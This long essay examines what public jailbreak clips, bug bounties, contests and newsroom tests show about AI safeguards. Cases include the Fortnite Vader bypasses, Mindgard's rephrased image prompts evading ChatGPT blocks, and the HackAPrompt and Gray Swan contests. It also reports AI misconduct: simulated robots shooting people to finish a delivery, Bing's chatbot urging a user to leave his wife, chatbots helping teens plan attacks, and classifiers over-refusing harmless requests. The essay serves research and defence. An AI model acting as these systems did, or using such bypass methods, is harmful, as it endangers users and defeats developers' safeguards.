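Viewers most often conclude from a successful jailbreak that safeguards are useless. An authentic recording shows that a safeguard failed at least once, but a viewer who generalizes from one chatbot to "AI", or even to "ChatGPT", can easily be wrong. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in control of an armed delivery robot in a simulation. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another scene,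 Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, never shot anyone.

So a headline about ChatGPT shooting people would fit one OpenAI model in that simulation but not its successor. A model that never shoots in 30 runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, by the formula for runs of refusals. The behaviour also wasn't a jailbreak, because the robot's only task was to deliver a package. Results from a simulated robot may not predict what a real one would do, but these runs were counted, unlike Max's.

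A second reading is that the company was careless. Government adviser David Sacks made a version of this claim about Fable 5, and a Tom's Hardware headline included his allegation that Anthropic had "refused" to fix the jailbreak. A refusal would be evidence of carelessness, but the jailbreak alone is not, because even a careful company can miss an attack nobody has tried before. The case for carelessness would be stronger if a serious technique still worked months after someone had reported it, and the company could have blocked it without making the product much less useful.

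Other viewers conclude that the AI secretly wants to do what it has just done. One of NDTV's commenters thought Max fired as if it had been waiting for the right prompt. Viewers had earlier read an eye-roll by Ameca, a humanoid robot, as a sign of rebellion, which its maker denied (Fortune, 2023). Howell had asked Max to play a robot that would like to shoot him, so its compliance is evidence only that it follows role-play requests. The simulation by Kezin and colleagues is better evidence of how a model tends to behave, because the task didn't involve shooting anyone, but it doesn't reveal a hidden wish either.

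People also commonly blame the user. Tangermann reported, for example, that OpenAI told the engineer who connected ChatGPT to a rifle that he had violated its policies. People who build armed robots are responsible for them. But developers install safeguards because some users will ask for harmful things, so a user's bad behaviour doesn't excuse the failure of a safeguard that should have stopped it.

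The performer may have meant the whole thing as a joke, but that doesn't settle whether someone else could use the same method seriously. PC Gamer joked about shooting YouTubers in its headline, but later in the article predicted that the first AI murder prompted by a civilian probably isn't far off.

### What a refusal supports

Viewers also read too much into refusals. Moments before the role-play request, Howell told Max that he hadn't realized AI was so safe. He was probably setting up the reversal, but a viewer could have sincerely believed it after hearing Max refuse so firmly. The refusals show only that Max declined those requests, in that wording and at that point in the conversation.

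A viewer who dislikes the refusal may instead call the chatbot censored, and this complaint is sometimes partly justified. Fable 5's classifiers blocked some harmless requests by design, though Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards acted, on average, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If a chatbot declines to explain something from an ordinary textbook, the viewer can reasonably suspect that a safeguard is too broad, but the refusal doesn't show that the company is hiding a truth. To support a charge of political censorship, a tester would have to ask the same model matched questions about opposing sides many times and show that it refused questions about one side more often.

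The remaining possibility is that the host wasn't very good at jailbreaking. Without a skilled attacker for comparison, viewers can't tell whether the safeguard was strong or the attempt was weak. An amateur's failure is still relevant to parents or employers who want to know what ordinary users might get out of a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring to someone worried about a patient expert.

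## Do AI developers treat these performances as test results?

A developer can check a clip in ways that viewers can't, because it may have the full conversation and the logs, and it can run the prompt again a thousand times. It may treat the clip as a publicity problem and want the embarrassment to stop, as a lead that its engineers try to reproduce and then fix, or as a measurement that changes its estimate of how often the safeguard fails. Companies have responded to embarrassing clips and followed up some of them as leads, but no developer in the cases below publicly treated a clip as a measurement.

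### Darth Vader's first morning in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and a synthetic voice imitating the late actor James Earl Jones spoke them. According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the character went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, and by 8:30 people on X were sharing a clip by the streamer Loserfruit. She had sworn at Vader while asking what food he ate. He repeated the swear word as he scolded her for it, and her friends whooped.

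GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) reports a well-known Fortnite leaker's claim that the character's rules included never saying or repeating an offensive word. If the leak is accurate, Loserfruit's clip shows a real bypass, though a very mild one.

About 40 minutes later, a user called GasSpares posted a worse clip, in which players led Vader to say a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a homophobic slur. GamesRadar couldn't tell how they had done this or whether someone had edited the clip. Epic cleared up much of the doubt in a reply under the post. Taylor-Hill reports in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that the company explained that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had changed the game so that he should not respond that way.

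Epic also told a Kotaku reporter that it had pushed a hotfix, a quick change to the live game, within 30 minutes of the swearing, "so this shouldn't happen again". It announced the fix publicly at 11:19 a.m., nearly three hours after Loserfruit's clip began to circulate, but the fix could have gone live well before then. If the 30 minutes ran from Loserfruit's clip, the first fix was probably in place by the time GasSpares posted, and Epic still needed another one for the slur.

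Epic treated at least the second clip as a lead to investigate, since it traced the slur to a cause and made a change. But a Disney character swearing in a game for all ages was also an obvious publicity problem. Epic's quick response doesn't show whether it was more concerned about the fault or the publicity.

### Fixing a case and fixing a class

Epic's reply to GasSpares described a fix for one exchange, but players were using several different tricks. Loserfruit's worked because Vader repeated a word while objecting to it. The slur came from a word with an innocent second meaning. PC Gamer also mentions signs that an old prank, in which a harmless-looking name sounds obscene when said aloud, would work on Vader.

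A list of banned words would stop the first trick. It could stop the second if the list included the slang word, but it would then also block the word's innocent uses. It would miss the third, because the name is obscene only when spoken.

A developer can fix a single case by blocking the known prompt or answer, but fixing the whole class requires a change that affects every variant. Epic, for example, could have checked how each reply would sound before Vader spoke it, or had the model trained on many puns so that it recognized new ones. This takes longer than adding a word to a list, and it can make the product worse, since a Vader who avoided every possible double meaning would be less enjoyable to talk to.

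Retrying the prompt from the original clip after a fix shows only whether the developer has fixed that case. To find out whether the fix also works on similar prompts, testers need new variants that nobody used in making it. Suppose the original prompt now fails 100 times out of 100, but 20 of 100 new puns still work. The developer could truthfully announce that the problem in the clip is gone, even though streamers could still break the character with other puns. Neither of Epic's statements gave such figures.

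Fixing the exact case first is still sensible because it stops the many people who only copy a famous prompt, even if an author like Pliny can soon write another.

### The viral image prompt of 2026

In spring 2026, ChatGPT users were sharing a prompt that produced odd, unsettling pictures. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined it in early May. The company reports in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that changing a word or two made the prompt produce images of sexual abuse, torture and killing. Its testers didn't specify a subject, but the prompt told ChatGPT that its usual limits no longer applied.

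Most people sharing the original prompt were probably just having fun. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), The News International's summary of a BBC investigation, describes the prompt as intended for humorous content. Mindgard followed up on the trend by reproducing the behaviour and varying the wording, and found a much more serious failure than the one people were laughing at.

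In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, Mindgard says it reported its findings to OpenAI in May and got an automated message. It believes OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but minor changes got round the block. Then the BBC contacted OpenAI, which replied: "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." The BBC's findings were in the news by 18 June.

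OpenAI had apparently still not responded to the May report when a Mindgard researcher published his own account on 22 June, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). OpenAI therefore answered the BBC publicly within weeks of sending Mindgard only an automatic reply. It looks as if the company was managing its publicity. However, if Mindgard is right about the earlier block, OpenAI had acted on either the report or the viral posts before the BBC contacted it, and may already have been working on the later safeguards.

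OpenAI's phrases "this trend" and "this type of prompt" suggest that it was trying to address a whole class of prompts. But on 14 July Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, because a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour after a minor change to the prompt. It suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier. Mindgard doesn't date the audit, so the altered prompt may have bypassed only OpenAI's first block, not the safeguards announced in June. Mindgard also sells AI security testing, so it benefits when customers think developers' own fixes are inadequate.

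The structure of OpenAI's safeguards helps explain how a fix could fail in this way. According to Malwarebytes, classifiers check the text of a request before ChatGPT generates an image, and a reasoning model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. A block on a particular wording works at the first stage, so a user can get round it by rephrasing the request. If slightly different prompts still produced images of torture, the second check, which shouldn't depend on the wording, was missing them too.

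OpenAI had already gone through a similar sequence that winter. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) dates another technique for generating sexualized images, including some of real people, to 1 January. Mindgard reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. Malwarebytes reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that Mindgard then adjusted the prompt and still got worrying images.

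In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that security researchers had found a fairly consistent way to get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. This suggests that neither company had solved the broader problem of explicit images. It isn't evidence that the June safeguards failed, because the method may have nothing in common with Mindgard's prompts.

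### Bing's shorter conversations

In an older case, Microsoft did the opposite and restricted a whole class of conversations at once. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who also co-hosts a technology podcast, published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. He had asked it to describe its hidden, darker side. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

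The day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited each chat to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day. Because the limits applied regardless of wording or subject, they prevented any conversation that needed a long build-up, including harmless ones that people were enjoying. Microsoft began to relax the limits within a week.

Although the change came soon after Roose's article, the article was probably only one of several causes. Other users had been posting strange exchanges with the chatbot for days, and Microsoft had already acknowledged before the article came out that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse it. The article was still an unusually useful lead because Roose published the full transcript, so engineers could see where the conversation had turned. The chatbot is long gone, and a limit of five questions would be hard to impose on today's products,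 which people use for work that lasts hours.

### What the bounty programmes pay for

AI companies run bug bounties to collect reports of flaws from outsiders, so they don't have to wait for a clip to go viral. But the main public programmes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

Since the early days of the genre, Google has treated jailbreaks in a user's "own session" as out of scope for its bounty program, while accepting hidden instructions that change a victim's account (Google, 2023). The difference is whether the attack harms someone else, and a host who coaxes a rude joke out of Gemini affects only their own conversation.

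Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate bounty for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google managers asking people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback function instead. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that this function records the context and the model version, which safety teams need in order to diagnose the behaviour and train the whole model against it.

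This argument is reasonable because an ordinary software flaw usually has a definite fix, so a company can pay the first person who finds it and then fix it. A jailbreak may be one of countless wordings that exploit the same weakness, and paying a bounty for each wording would not fix the weakness itself. Google's feedback function also collects two of the details that clips most often lack, but it offers no money, whereas a video may earn some.

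OpenAI is more specific about what it doesn't want. OpenAI (2026) gives two examples of jailbreaks that are outside the scope of its public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March: those that make a model use rude language and those that return information anyone can easily find with a search engine. A clip like Loserfruit's would be excluded as rude language, and the heist scene probably as easily found information. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. Mindgard's image prompt might have met the harm condition, since it could apparently produce sexual deepfakes of real people. But small changes easily got round the early block, which would have counted against it on the requirement for a discrete fix.

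OpenAI also sets a minimum success rate for some flaws. If hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. A trick that works once in 50 tries would fall far short of that rate, even though it would make a good video.

Under rules dated May 2026, Anthropic's public bounty covers only flaws in its infrastructure and code. The company asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it also excludes tests of the models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

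Private programmes pay larger rewards for jailbreaks, but only for techniques that are both broad and dangerous. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak on biological dangers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited experienced testers to attack unreleased classifiers.

| Programme | Main target | Top reward | Who can take part |
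|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty, 2025 | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty, from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited testers |

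### Why a performer might stay away

These programmes are unattractive to entertainers because they cover narrow subjects and require confidentiality, while a live streamer reveals a flaw as soon as they find it. OpenAI makes everyone it accepts for the Bio Bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic supports eventual publication in its public bounty rules, but asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists without its written permission.

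Launch-day posts have a similar problem. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a bounty report within three business days, but public interest in a launch may have faded by then. Some jailbreakers, like Pliny, also want their data to be public. A famous jailbreaker's absence from a company's list of rewarded researchers is therefore weak evidence about the quality of their findings.

Publishing a jailbreak carries a risk that performers tend to ignore. A developer that learns of a dangerous technique privately may be able to block it before others copy it, but if the developer learns of it from a stream, viewers can already start copying it. This matters little for a swearing Darth Vader and a great deal for a universal jailbreak on pathogens. Companies roughly follow this distinction when deciding which findings can be reported openly and which must be kept confidential.

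Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bounty policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme. It is therefore unclear whether the promise covers someone who emails in a jailbreak.

### Watching, recruiting and banning jailbreakers

Despite the exclusions, developers may pay attention to public jailbreaks. In a safeguards report from May 2025, Anthropic said it pays outside companies to monitor public forums, black markets and other sources for signs of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes such partnerships, a bounty and offline classifiers as ways to quickly find universal jailbreaks and respond to them.

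Later that month, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media, so a viewer can submit one even if the performer doesn't. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form is for jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats. In July 2026, Anthropic opened another channel, through the bounty platform HackerOne, for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

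These promises and procedures don't show how Anthropic handled any particular clip. Its response to Pliny's Fable 5 post is better evidence of that. The company says it examined his examples before denying that he had beaten its classifiers, so it treated the post as a claim to investigate.

Developers recruit from the same community. For its 2025 bounty, Anthropic sought experienced red-teamers and people with demonstrated expertise in finding jailbreaks, which a public record of successful jailbreaks can demonstrate. Some jailbreakers work for AI companies, but a company that hires them for their skill doesn't necessarily accept every claim in their videos.

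People can also lose their accounts for the same activity. OpenAI cut off the engineer with the motorized rifle in response to his viral performance, though it said it objected to his conduct. OpenAI regards account bans as themselves a safeguard, since its public bounty pays for reports of ways to evade them.

A jailbreaker therefore can't be sure whether a developer will treat them as a useful tester or a rule-breaker. Applicants to the Bio Bounty must already have a ChatGPT account, so someone OpenAI had banned for earlier jailbreak attempts, even skillful ones, might be unable to apply.

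### From a public trick to a count

Developers sometimes turn public jailbreaks into measurements, but they have to run repeated trials to do so. Anthropic's outside partner repeatedly tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and Zhu and colleagues ran repeated trials of jailbreaks that outsiders had reported. The original posts and reports supplied only the techniques.

OpenAI's earlier *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed the same logic. It asked for one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its safety questions, starting from a clean chat. A performer who got an answer to one question after an hour of conversation would not have met the challenge, even if it made a striking clip.

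Counts are just as useful after a fix. Malwarebytes cites a test of Grok in which reporters got sexualized images from 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) and, five days later, from 29 of 43 (67 per cent). With so few prompts, a difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed, so the test is only weak evidence of an improvement. The second count is still strong evidence that the problem remained common, which a single new clip could not have established.

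Anthropic published a success rate for the classifier it built after the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, but that report was not a performance. Epic gave no comparable rate in its announcements about Vader, nor did OpenAI in its reply to the BBC. A company mainly concerned about bad publicity has little reason to publish one, because even a good rate would remind customers that the safeguard sometimes fails.

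### When a developer says nothing

Mindgard also tried its image prompt on Grok. It found the problem on 11 June, reported it to Grok's developer the next day and received an automated response. A month later, Axios asked the company for comment for its article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) and got no reply.

When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok repeatedly refused. The developer might have quietly changed something, or Axios might have been unlucky. Mindgard had a video of the prompt working the previous weekend, and it said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. If the prompt worked on one try in ten, five tries in a row would all fail 59 per cent of the time. Axios doesn't say how many times it tried, so Grok's refusals don't show whether the developer had changed something or the prompt only worked some of the time.

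Some of the images may not have broken the developer's rules. The terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent material in response to suggestive language. A company that considers an output permitted has nothing to fix, and it may not want to explain that to a reporter.

Developers have other reasons to keep quiet. Confirming that a technique works would advertise it, and describing the fix could help people get around it. A company may also have suspended an account or adjusted a classifier without telling the person who sent the report. An automated reply doesn't show that anyone read the report.

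## What would turn a performance into usable evidence?

Developers can learn much more from a public jailbreak if its author counted the attempts, tested a system that stayed the same, and decided beforehand what would count as success. Three contests open to the public have worked roughly like this.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest that gave language models ordinary jobs, such as translating a sentence, and challenged people to make the models print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key instead. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), entrants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Gray Swan followed in March with a month-long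 contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

| | HackAPrompt | Anthropic's challenge | Gray Swan's contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 2,800 | 339 | Almost 2,000 |
| Attempts | More than 600,000 prompts | More than 300,000 chat interactions | About 1.8 million |
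| Target | Three models, ten tasks | One model with fixed classifiers | 22 models, 44 scenarios |
| Scoring rule | The model printed the phrase or key | An AI grader found enough detail in the answer | An AI judge found a policy violation, and experts heard appeals |
| Successes | Entrants solved nine of the ten tasks | Four entrants or teams passed all eight questions | More than 62,000 |
| Prizes | $37,500 | $55,000 | $171,800 |

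### What counting and a fixed target add

HackAPrompt's entrants could try out prompts in an online playground before submitting their best ones. Only 7.7 per cent of the 560,161 playground prompts worked, compared with 83 per cent of the 41,596 that people submitted. A clip is like a submission, because the performer has usually thrown away the failures first. (The playground figure isn't a complete record of failure either, since some entrants tested their prompts elsewhere.)

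The organizers reran every submitted prompt with the model on its most predictable setting before awarding points, so a screenshot of one lucky answer would not have been enough.

A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of about 3.4 per cent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7 per cent because it divides by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. A performer who says "it worked one time in eight" should therefore say whether that means eight messages or eight conversations.

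For the first five days of Anthropic's challenge, nobody passed all eight questions. Four entrants or teams did so in the last two days. A podcaster recording on the fifth day could truthfully have said that the system was undefeated. Anthropic didn't change its classifiers during the challenge, so a weaker classifier can't explain the late successes. Practice probably helped, and the prize money, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may have too.

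The scoring was much stricter than relying on a host's reaction. An AI grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and checked whether the two shared enough detail. The grader made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for one question, though Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26 per cent of all results.

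People still had to decide what the successes meant. Anthropic judged that one of the four winning entries was a universal jailbreak and another was a borderline case, partly because its author had to feed the model parts of the last answer. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks.

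Full records can also show which part of a system failed. Before its public challenge, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on a prototype, in which 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that one entry looked like a universal jailbreak until they investigated. The classifier had caught the harmful text, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user. On video, the classifier itself would have appeared to fail.

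Nobody in that bounty found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would have done just as well. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a later version on ordinary traffic, where its classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Few performers also ask a chatbot harmless questions on the same subject, which would show whether it can distinguish them from harmful ones.

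### What contests still miss

Contest entrants are not typical users. Valen Tagliabue was a HackAPrompt winner before he became the first person to pass all eight of Anthropic's questions. The 339 people in Anthropic's challenge spent an average of about 11 hours each. That total may leave out people who tried and passed none of the questions, because 339 is also the number who passed the first one. Four winning entries out of 339 participants therefore don't mean that about 1 per cent of the public could do the same.

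Prizes influence contestants much as views influence performers. HackAPrompt gave double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best attack on FlanT5, an open model from Google. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected GPT-3, the default, to draw the most attacks, but entrants sent about five times as many prompts to ChatGPT and about four times as many to FlanT5. Gray Swan avoided part of this problem by hiding the models' names, so contestants couldn't concentrate on the most famous one. But it added OpenAI's o3 late, which may have made that model look more vulnerable than it was.

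The goals can be artificial too. A computer can instantly check whether a model has printed "I have been PWNED", but printing it gives an attacker no new capability. Anthropic's goal was more realistic, though when the company announced the results of its earlier bounty, Willison complained about its focus on universal jailbreaks. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic chose this focus because a novice building a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Reporting how many people passed each question, as Anthropic did for the public challenge, satisfies both concerns.

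Anthropic also points out that its entrants had it easier than real attackers. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. In a real product, the company could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

All these results describe systems that companies have since replaced, but the format is still in use. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne's red-teamers and several outside organizations for attacking Anthropic's next generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Gray Swan now runs its prompt-injection contest repeatedly, with four rounds between April and August 2026 alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty aimed at the kind of agent software that customers use.

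### A newsroom test of ten chatbots

Journalists can also count responses, as CNN did with the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, when they tested the default free versions of ten chatbots between 5 November and 11 December 2025. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes two invented teenagers, one American and one Irish, whose questions suggested mental distress before moving on to targets and weapons. Cueto, in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, reports 720 responses across 18 scenarios.

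If the responses were divided equally, each chatbot gave 72, which is consistent with the published percentages. Perplexity gave usable help in 100 per cent of its tests, Meta AI in 97 per cent, DeepSeek in 96 per cent and ChatGPT in 61 per cent. Claude refused 68 per cent of the time and Snapchat's My AI 54 per cent.

Readers know the number of responses, so they can judge which differences are meaningful. ChatGPT clearly did better than Perplexity. The gap between Claude and My AI is less certain. If every response were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Responses within the same scenario probably weren't independent, which makes a chance gap more likely.

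The testers also recorded whether each chatbot tried to discourage the teenager. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots did so in 12 per cent of cases on average. Claude did so in 76 per cent, so the other nine must have averaged about 5 per cent.

The test measured whether the chatbots detected a harmful purpose that the teenagers had revealed, for example by hinting at an attack on a school before asking for directions to it, a request that would otherwise be harmless. This wasn't really a test of jailbreaking, because an attacker normally hides such a purpose.

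Several companies objected. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and described them as adversarial tactics designed to get past its safeguards, which seems inconsistent with users who revealed their intentions. Meta said that simulated conversations didn't reflect how people behave. That is a fair objection to using the percentages to estimate how often real teenagers get such help, but Meta also told the Irish Examiner that it had fixed the problem, so there was evidently a real one. Google replied that the model tested no longer powered Gemini, which readers can take into account only because they know the test dates.

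CCDH concludes in its summary of *Killer Apps* that most companies are choosing not to use existing guardrails. The test can't establish what companies chose or why, but it does show that better behaviour was possible at the time, because one of the ten chatbots managed it fairly often. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* found the results eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour, which seems about right. They are still much more informative than a video of one bad reply would be, such as DeepSeek wishing someone a happy shooting.

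### Harms that experts leave out

In each of these tests, the organizers decided what counted as harm. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and observations at three public red-teaming events to examine whose interests such tests protect and who gets to define problematic behaviour. The project was a collaboration between Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

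*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* offers some evidence that professionals overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user because of how they think about risk. A data set of forbidden questions may cover explosives thoroughly but leave out who is talking to the chatbot and what they have been discussing for the past hour.

Vanniall's test of Muse shows what an outsider can add. She based it on her own encounter with a fan, and a specialist in biological weapons would be unlikely to think of such a test. One example can't establish how often laypeople notice what experts miss, but it is a good reason to let laypeople choose some of the questions.

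The public may be less useful for judging the answers. Most people can recognize humiliation or bullying without help, but few can tell whether a chemical procedure would work. *Experimental Publics*, a paper about public red teaming, distinguishes "instrumental" feedback from "deliberative" feedback. A list of tricks that work is instrumental because it helps a developer repair its product. An argument about whether a chatbot should imitate Vanniall at all is closer to deliberative feedback, and people can have it without measuring a success rate.

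Timing limits what performers can achieve. As summarized in the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, Singh and colleagues observe that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development, but entertainers nearly always test systems after launch. They also observe that these exercises can teach people about the limits of AI tools, which a show may do rather well.

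### A protocol for creators

A creator could borrow most of what makes these tests useful with seven steps.

1. Name the exact product, model version, account type and settings. Start each try in a new conversation, with saved memories and custom instructions turned off.
2. Before filming, write down the goal, the rule that forbids it, what will count as success and how many tries there will be.
3. Ask the question plainly first, as many times as the disguised version.
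4. Keep an uncut recording and the full text of every try.
5. Put the same requests to another model, and time how long it takes to find the answer with a web search.
6. Have someone who knows the subject judge the answers without knowing which product or wording produced them.
7. Report the finding privately to the developer before publishing it.

Testers can easily forget to record the account type. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that after the GAO's covert tests in spring 2026, the maker of Grok objected that the testers had used a paid American account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates differently.

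Posting the goal online before filming would prevent a host from changing it afterwards to fit whatever happened. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming exercises in terms of the AI system and what it can access, the people involved, the weakness, and the harm that could follow. A host can state most of these in a sentence or two.

The web search used for comparison should be timed, because a chatbot can save an attacker time even when it reveals nothing new. The companies in the GAO test complained that it had no control group to show what a search engine would have found. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. A timed search by people with similar skills could have tested that claim.

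Creators shouldn't apply the protocol to weapons or other dangerous subjects, where even checking the answers can be risky or illegal. To show that role-play can weaken a chatbot's refusals, they can use a harmless rule instead.

### The killer in the library

Suppose a public library offers a reading app called PageTurner. Under its published rules, it won't reveal the ending of a crime novel. The host of a book podcast wants to test whether role-play can make the app name the murderer, by asking it to write the detective's diary entry from the day after the case is solved.

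The host first posts a plan to send PageTurner version 2.1 20 plain requests and 20 diary requests, each in a new conversation, using a free adult account with default settings. A rival app, Bookworm, will get the same 40 requests. A request succeeds if the reply names the right murderer. A librarian who has read the novel will judge the replies in random order, without seeing the requests or the apps' names.

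At two minutes each, the 80 conversations take less than three hours. These are the invented results:

| App and request | Tries | Refused | Answered, but didn't name the murderer | Named the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageTurner, plain | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| PageTurner, diary | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Bookworm, plain | 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Bookworm, diary | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The diary almost certainly made a difference to PageTurner. If it hadn't, a gap as large as 1 versus 9 successes would occur less than one time in a hundred. The true success rate is much less certain, because 9 successes out of 20 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent.

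A host who counted every reply that wasn't a refusal would have claimed 15 successes with the diary. But in six of those replies, PageTurner blamed the wrong character or wrote a moody diary entry that named nobody. The librarian would notice, but listeners who hadn't read the book might not.

Asking Bookworm directly who the killer was worked nearly as often as asking it to write the diary. A clip of Bookworm writing the diary and naming the killer would therefore look like a clever jailbreak even though the diary added little. If Bookworm has no rule against spoilers, none of its answers is a jailbreak.

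The host also finds the murderer's name through a web search in 40 seconds, so the jailbreak provides practically no capability gain. An accurate headline would be that PageTurner gave away the ending in 9 of 20 role-play attempts and 1 of 20 plain ones. The results don't support a general claim such as "AI can't keep a secret."

The show can still be entertaining. The episode can play the funniest diary entry, mention that it came from the third of 20 tries, and link to the table and the full recording. Before the episode airs, the host sends everything to PageTurner's developer and allows two weeks for a fix. If the developer announces one, the host can repeat the diary request and then try other kinds of fiction.

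### Publishing the result without the recipe

Publishing a jailbreak tells people about a weakness in something they use, and it can make a developer respond faster, as the BBC's investigation of Mindgard's image prompt may have done. The GAO's report has also put pressure on companies and politicians. The companies told investigators that they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans at least one hearing on AI safety early next year.

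The main argument against publishing a jailbreak method is that people will copy it. People did copy the DAN prompt, but that doesn't establish how many used it to do harm.

Copied attacks can also endanger users of other products. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. One template, which needed only a new harmful task inserted each time, succeeded on between 45 and 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33 per cent for two models from other companies. All of these models are old now, but a performer who tells only one developer about a trick may still leave other companies' customers exposed.

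A harmless target doesn't entirely solve this problem. Schulhoff and colleagues released their collection of prompts, most of which only tried to elicit a silly phrase, but they acknowledge that an attacker could substitute a request for private medical information. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is more cautious and keeps the leaderboard built on its strongest attacks private, partly to prevent misuse.

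The host can tell viewers which product failed, how often, how badly and in whose judgement, and show the result without revealing the wording of the prompt, which an attacker would need. If the answer itself is dangerous, the host can describe it instead of displaying it.

The GAO published a table of what each chatbot had provided, such as a method and a location for an attack, and explained that it had checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It said it had used common techniques to get round the safeguards but did not name them, so readers could understand the danger without being able to repeat the test.

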